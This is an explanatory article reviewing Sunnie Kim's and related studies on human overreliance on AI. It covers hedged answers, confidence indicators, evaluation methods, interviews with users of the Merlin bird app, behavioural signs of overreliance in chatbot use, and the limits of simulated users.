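The group that saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less than the group that saw no hedges, and was significantly more accurate. The impersonal group moved in the same direction, but not by a significant amount. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't show that first-person hedges work better. Within the impersonal group, a hedge lowered agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, a bigger drop than the one from 79.5% to 73.4% in the first-person group. The wording most clearly affected people's desire to use the system again,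 which was lowest in the first-person group.

Hedges reduced overreliance but somewhat increased underreliance. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and an impersonal one raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.2% with the first-person hedge and from 94.8% to 83.1% with the impersonal one. Kim and her colleagues had not planned to split the results by whether the AI was right, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

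The hedges helped even though the researchers placed them at random, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged responses and 23.0% of unhedged ones. A randomly placed hedge would be of little use to someone with no way to check.

Hedging also did not undo the harm that wrong answers caused. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people without the AI were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, although both groups could search the web.

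Hedges should work better when they appear only on wrong answers, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test of this in a collaborative task. When the researchers placed hedges only where the model was wrong, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, with little effect on acceptance of what the model got right. When they placed hedges using the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of the hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. Where a hedge fell on something correct, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%.

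By default, models hedge too rarely for users to take confident wording as a good sign that an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

Interface designers could show a confidence score or label instead, but these can also mislead. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people one chatbot exchange each, some with bad advice, such as watering a snake plant every day. Among people shown a confidence indicator, those who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made almost exactly the same difference to the ratings. In interviews, people disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer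 was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

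## How Kim wants AI systems to be evaluated

In her dissertation, Kim arranges AI evaluation methods by how closely they resemble real use. They range from technology-centred methods, such as benchmarks, to human-centred methods, in which people judge a system with a particular use in mind or use it for their own purposes.

| Method | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Fast, cheap, easy to repeat for each new model | Leaves out users altogether |
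| Human ratings without context | Human judgement of qualities such as fluency | Raters don't know what the output is for |
| AI models as judges or users | Nearly the scale of a benchmark | The model may not judge or behave as people do |
| Human ratings in context | Raters judge an output against a stated purpose | Costs more, and raters only imagine the use |
| Studies of real use | Real users with their own goals, who can explain their reasons | Slow, usually small, tied to one setting |

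HIVE and the language-model experiments fall between these extremes. Participants made real decisions, but about questions the researchers had chosen. To get closer to real use, Kim studied an app that people already had on their phones.

### Twenty users of a bird app

Merlin is a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. In July and August 2022, Kim and her colleagues interviewed 20 of its active users for about an hour each. They chose people with different levels of knowledge about birds and AI. Seven knew little about birds, and seven had years of experience or worked with birds. Five used, studied or worked with AI every day, and two didn't know that Merlin used AI. The interviews led to two papers in 2023, one about explanations and one about trust.

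Participants first filled in a survey about what they wanted to know about Merlin's AI, and were curious about nearly everything. But when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, most said they wouldn't make much. The survey alone would have suggested strong demand for technical detail. Everyone did want information that would help them use the app better. Eight people wanted the app to display its confidence, and another wanted it to mark where in a recording it had detected each species, which would make its answer easier to check.

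They also had more uses for explanations than laboratory studies usually test. Fourteen would use them to get better at identifying birds, and seven to decide when to trust the app. Four wanted to learn how to give Merlin better photos and recordings. Three with AI expertise wanted to send its developers more precise corrections.

Kim and her colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they drew mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three real identifications, two of which were wrong.

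| Explanation | How participants reacted |
|---|---|
| Heatmap over the photo | Opinions were the most divided. Many complained that it just highlighted the bird. |
| Similar photos from the training data | Easy to understand, but didn't show which features had mattered. |
| Named features with weights | Close to how birders reason, but the features were too general and the numbers confused people. |
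| Parts of the photo matched to parts of other photos (prototypes) | The favourite of 14 people, though some found it cluttered. |

These preferences can guide designers, but people in HIVE who saw real prototype explanations still believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The mock-ups may also have been clearer than any explanation Merlin's models could produce. One participant warned that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to someone learning about birds.

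### Trusting the app and still checking it

Most participants said Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten. They trusted it, partly because they respected the Cornell lab, but they judged its identifications one at a time. They were more suspicious if it named a species rare in the area, or if they had seen a "little brown bird", the birders' term for many small species that even experts confuse. Some compared their photo with the app's reference photos, tried to spot a bird they had only heard, or asked other birders. Four disregarded any identification they couldn't confirm.

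This is close to the selective reliance that Kim wants, but it depended heavily on what people knew about birds. Three beginners said they had no way to tell whether the app was right. Even the experts' rules of thumb are reliable only if Merlin tends to get the same birds wrong as people do, and Kim and her colleagues point out that image classifiers often make different mistakes from humans.

Participants used Merlin whenever they had the chance, but were more selective when interviewers described two hypothetical cases with higher stakes. In one, a vet had to identify a sick bird before treating it. Some participants would have suggested Merlin as a starting point. Others doubted that it could identify a bird that a vet could not, and one suspected that its training data contained few sick birds. In the other case, participants could win or lose money on a game show. Several would have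 used Merlin to identify a sound or to answer quickly, but some would have preferred a field guide or other birders if they had time.

Kim and her colleagues sorted the influences on trust into three groups:

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| The person | Knowledge of the subject, ability to judge the AI and its outputs, skill in using it |
| The AI | Perceived ability, integrity and good intentions, popularity, familiarity, ease of use |
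| The context | Difficulty of the task, risks and benefits, circumstances such as time pressure, reputation of the developers and of the field |

Kim and her colleagues interviewed 20 satisfied users of one app, who can't represent AI users in general. They say they deliberately gave up breadth to understand one setting in depth. They expect some of the factors to matter elsewhere, and want surveys and experiments to measure their effects. Their reasoning is a good defence of the list of factors, since one clear case can show that a factor exists, but not of treating the counts as estimates of how common a view is. The interviewers also relied on users' descriptions of how they checked the app, and didn't watch them do it.

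### Advice for other researchers

Kim's main recommendation is to test AI systems and features on people before releasing them, because even well-meant features can backfire. She says researchers should choose their methods according to what they want to learn and the money, time and expertise they have. She also recommends combining self-report with behavioural measures, because the two can conflict, as they did in her language-model experiment.

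Kim also advises researchers to write study instructions in everyday words, such as "photo" instead of "image", and to keep tasks simple enough for participants to do. One model in HIVE had 511 decision points, so her team simplified it.

A newer problem with online studies is that participants may have a language model answer for them, so some of the data comes from simulated people instead of real ones. Kim suggests excluding people who answer implausibly fast, give identical or irrelevant answers, or fail questions about the task. She also includes questions that bots can see but people can't, though these may not catch an AI agent that reads the screen as a person would.

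Kim wants researchers to test AI systems in interactive use and to involve users in designing both the systems and the tests. The Merlin interviews show why users' involvement matters, since participants noticed that features such as "white body" were too vague to help and suggested terms that birders use, such as "wingbars".

### Measuring overreliance in a conversation

Real conversations with a chatbot are much messier than Kim's experiments, in which people saw one prepared response to each question. Kim and 16 co-authors take up this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025), a paper led by Lujain Ibrahim. They define overreliance as relying on a language model beyond its capabilities. That includes accepting wrong outputs, as in Kim's usual definition, but also delegating decisions that a person shouldn't.

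They identify three reasons why existing measures don't work well for language models:

- **Conversations have no single decision point.** An early suggestion can shape how someone thinks about a problem, even if they never explicitly accept it.
- **Answers are long and mixed.** Someone might accept an argument but reject the recommendation, or keep one paragraph and discard another.
- **People use the same model for very different tasks.** A wrong date is easy to score, but career advice may have no agreed right answer.

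For the first two problems, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a model's text ends up in the user's work and how its influence changes from turn to turn. They also recommend tracking things like source-checking, confidence and, for personal advice, wellbeing.

For tasks without a right answer, Kim and her coauthors propose judging reliance by its outcome rather than by the model's output. A person relies appropriately if they rely on the model and achieve their goal, and overrelies if they rely on it and fail. They underrely if they fail without the model but would have succeeded by relying on it.

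This lets researchers study advice, but it makes their judgments depend partly on luck. Someone who follows sensible career advice and then loses the job in a recession would count as overrelying, while someone who follows terrible advice and gets lucky would not. To identify underreliance, researchers also have to know what would have happened if the person had relied on the model. They could address much of this by randomly assigning people to different designs and comparing average outcomes, but they still couldn't tell who had overrelied.

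Some outcomes also take years to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that people will lose skills they no longer practise, and that writing and ideas will become more alike. A one-hour experiment can't detect either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls for evaluation at the level of society as well as the model and the user.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could stop rewarding unwarranted confidence and train models to express uncertainty accurately. Designers could add friction, such as an extra click before an important step. Schools and companies could teach people what the models get wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues don't test these remedies, and Kim's experiments with hedges suggest that some will also increase underreliance.

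### What copying and pasting can reveal

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to detect overreliance from what people do while they work. They gave 77 people a chatbot based on GPT-4 and secretly instructed it to make plausible mistakes. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each round of ranking, 15 for the summary, and 15 for the trip plan.

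For the summary and the trip plan, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the final answer. There were 11 possible errors in the summary and 20 in the trip plan. For the ranking, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut these records into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They found 154 groups and kept the 54 in which overreliance was similar for new participants. Of those, 18 had clearly high or low overreliance.

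People who overrelied more tended to:

- paste long passages without editing them, five or six times a minute in the trip task, compared with one to three times for people who overrelied less
- go back to the chatbot for each item they ranked
- jump between large blocks of text without making detailed edits
- pause, question the chatbot's answer, and then accept it anyway.

The fifth pattern is reading the task carefully at the start, which was common among people who overrelied less. Pausing before accepting an answer is perhaps the most interesting pattern, though it came from only nine people. One of them wrote that they had discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". A designer who counted follow-up questions as a sign of critical thinking would have misread this behaviour.

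The link with copying partly reflects how the study measures reliance, since anyone who pastes more of a chatbot's text will usually end up with more of its planted errors. The study also can't detect underreliance. A participant who ignored the chatbot completely would have kept none of its errors and scored very well on the summary and the trip, even if the chatbot's correct information would have helped. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure could explain some of the behaviour and that they have too little data to build a predictive model.

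### Cost, speed and simulated users

Human studies are expensive and slow. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations between people and nine language models. By the time researchers publish such a study, developers have often replaced the models in it.

Ibrahim and colleagues reply that better models make measurement more important, because their remaining errors are harder to spot. That is probably true of each error, but the total amount of overreliance also matters. If people accept half the errors of a model that is wrong 20 times in 100, they overrely 10 times, compared with once for a better model that is wrong once, even if everyone accepts that error. Better models could therefore reduce overreliance overall, unless people start trusting them with much more important decisions. Some findings from older studies, such as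 that sources help more than explanations, may also hold for newer models, but the exact acceptance rates probably won't.

Simulated users would solve the problem of speed. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user and compared its ratings of AI assistants with those from real users. Giving the simulator a detailed profile of a user raised the correlation between the two from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents, at less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. However, they built the profiles from real people's conversations, which still had to be collected first.

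*InterviewPlayground* (2026) makes an even stronger case. Its simulations of AI interviewers predicted the results of 15 studies with 450 people, with an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures. AI judges can also be useful, though less so where mistakes matter most. In *ComPASS* (2026), which tests AI systems for social support, a model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.66 overall, but only at 0.4 to 0.6 for safety.

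These results support using simulations to compare systems, but simulated users differ from people in ways that matter for reliance. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were more cooperative, objected less when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. They also found that simulated users were least accurate when standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English.

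*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) is the most direct test, for Kim's purposes, of whether simulated users can replace people in reliance studies. It compares simulated users with 50 people from an earlier experiment, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded unsure, people relied on it between 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the subject. One simulated user relied on it between 66% and 93% of the time, and another never relied on it, however confident it sounded. Even the best simulator was off by 22.5 percentage points on average, compared with 27.2 for guessing the overall human average every time.

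Wang and Hu tested open models that are far weaker than today's best, so newer ones might do better. But greater capability could also make a simulator worse, because a strong model would correctly answer many questions that people get wrong. To predict overreliance, it would have to accept the same wrong answers that people accept.

A sensible compromise is to use simulations to narrow down a long list of designs and then test the best few on people. This fits Kim's advice to match the method to the purpose, and she has used automation in her own research. To count reported incidents of overreliance, she and her co-authors on the Ibrahim paper had three language models label 1,339 entries in a database of AI incidents. They counted an incident only if all three models agreed, and one author checked the models' labels.
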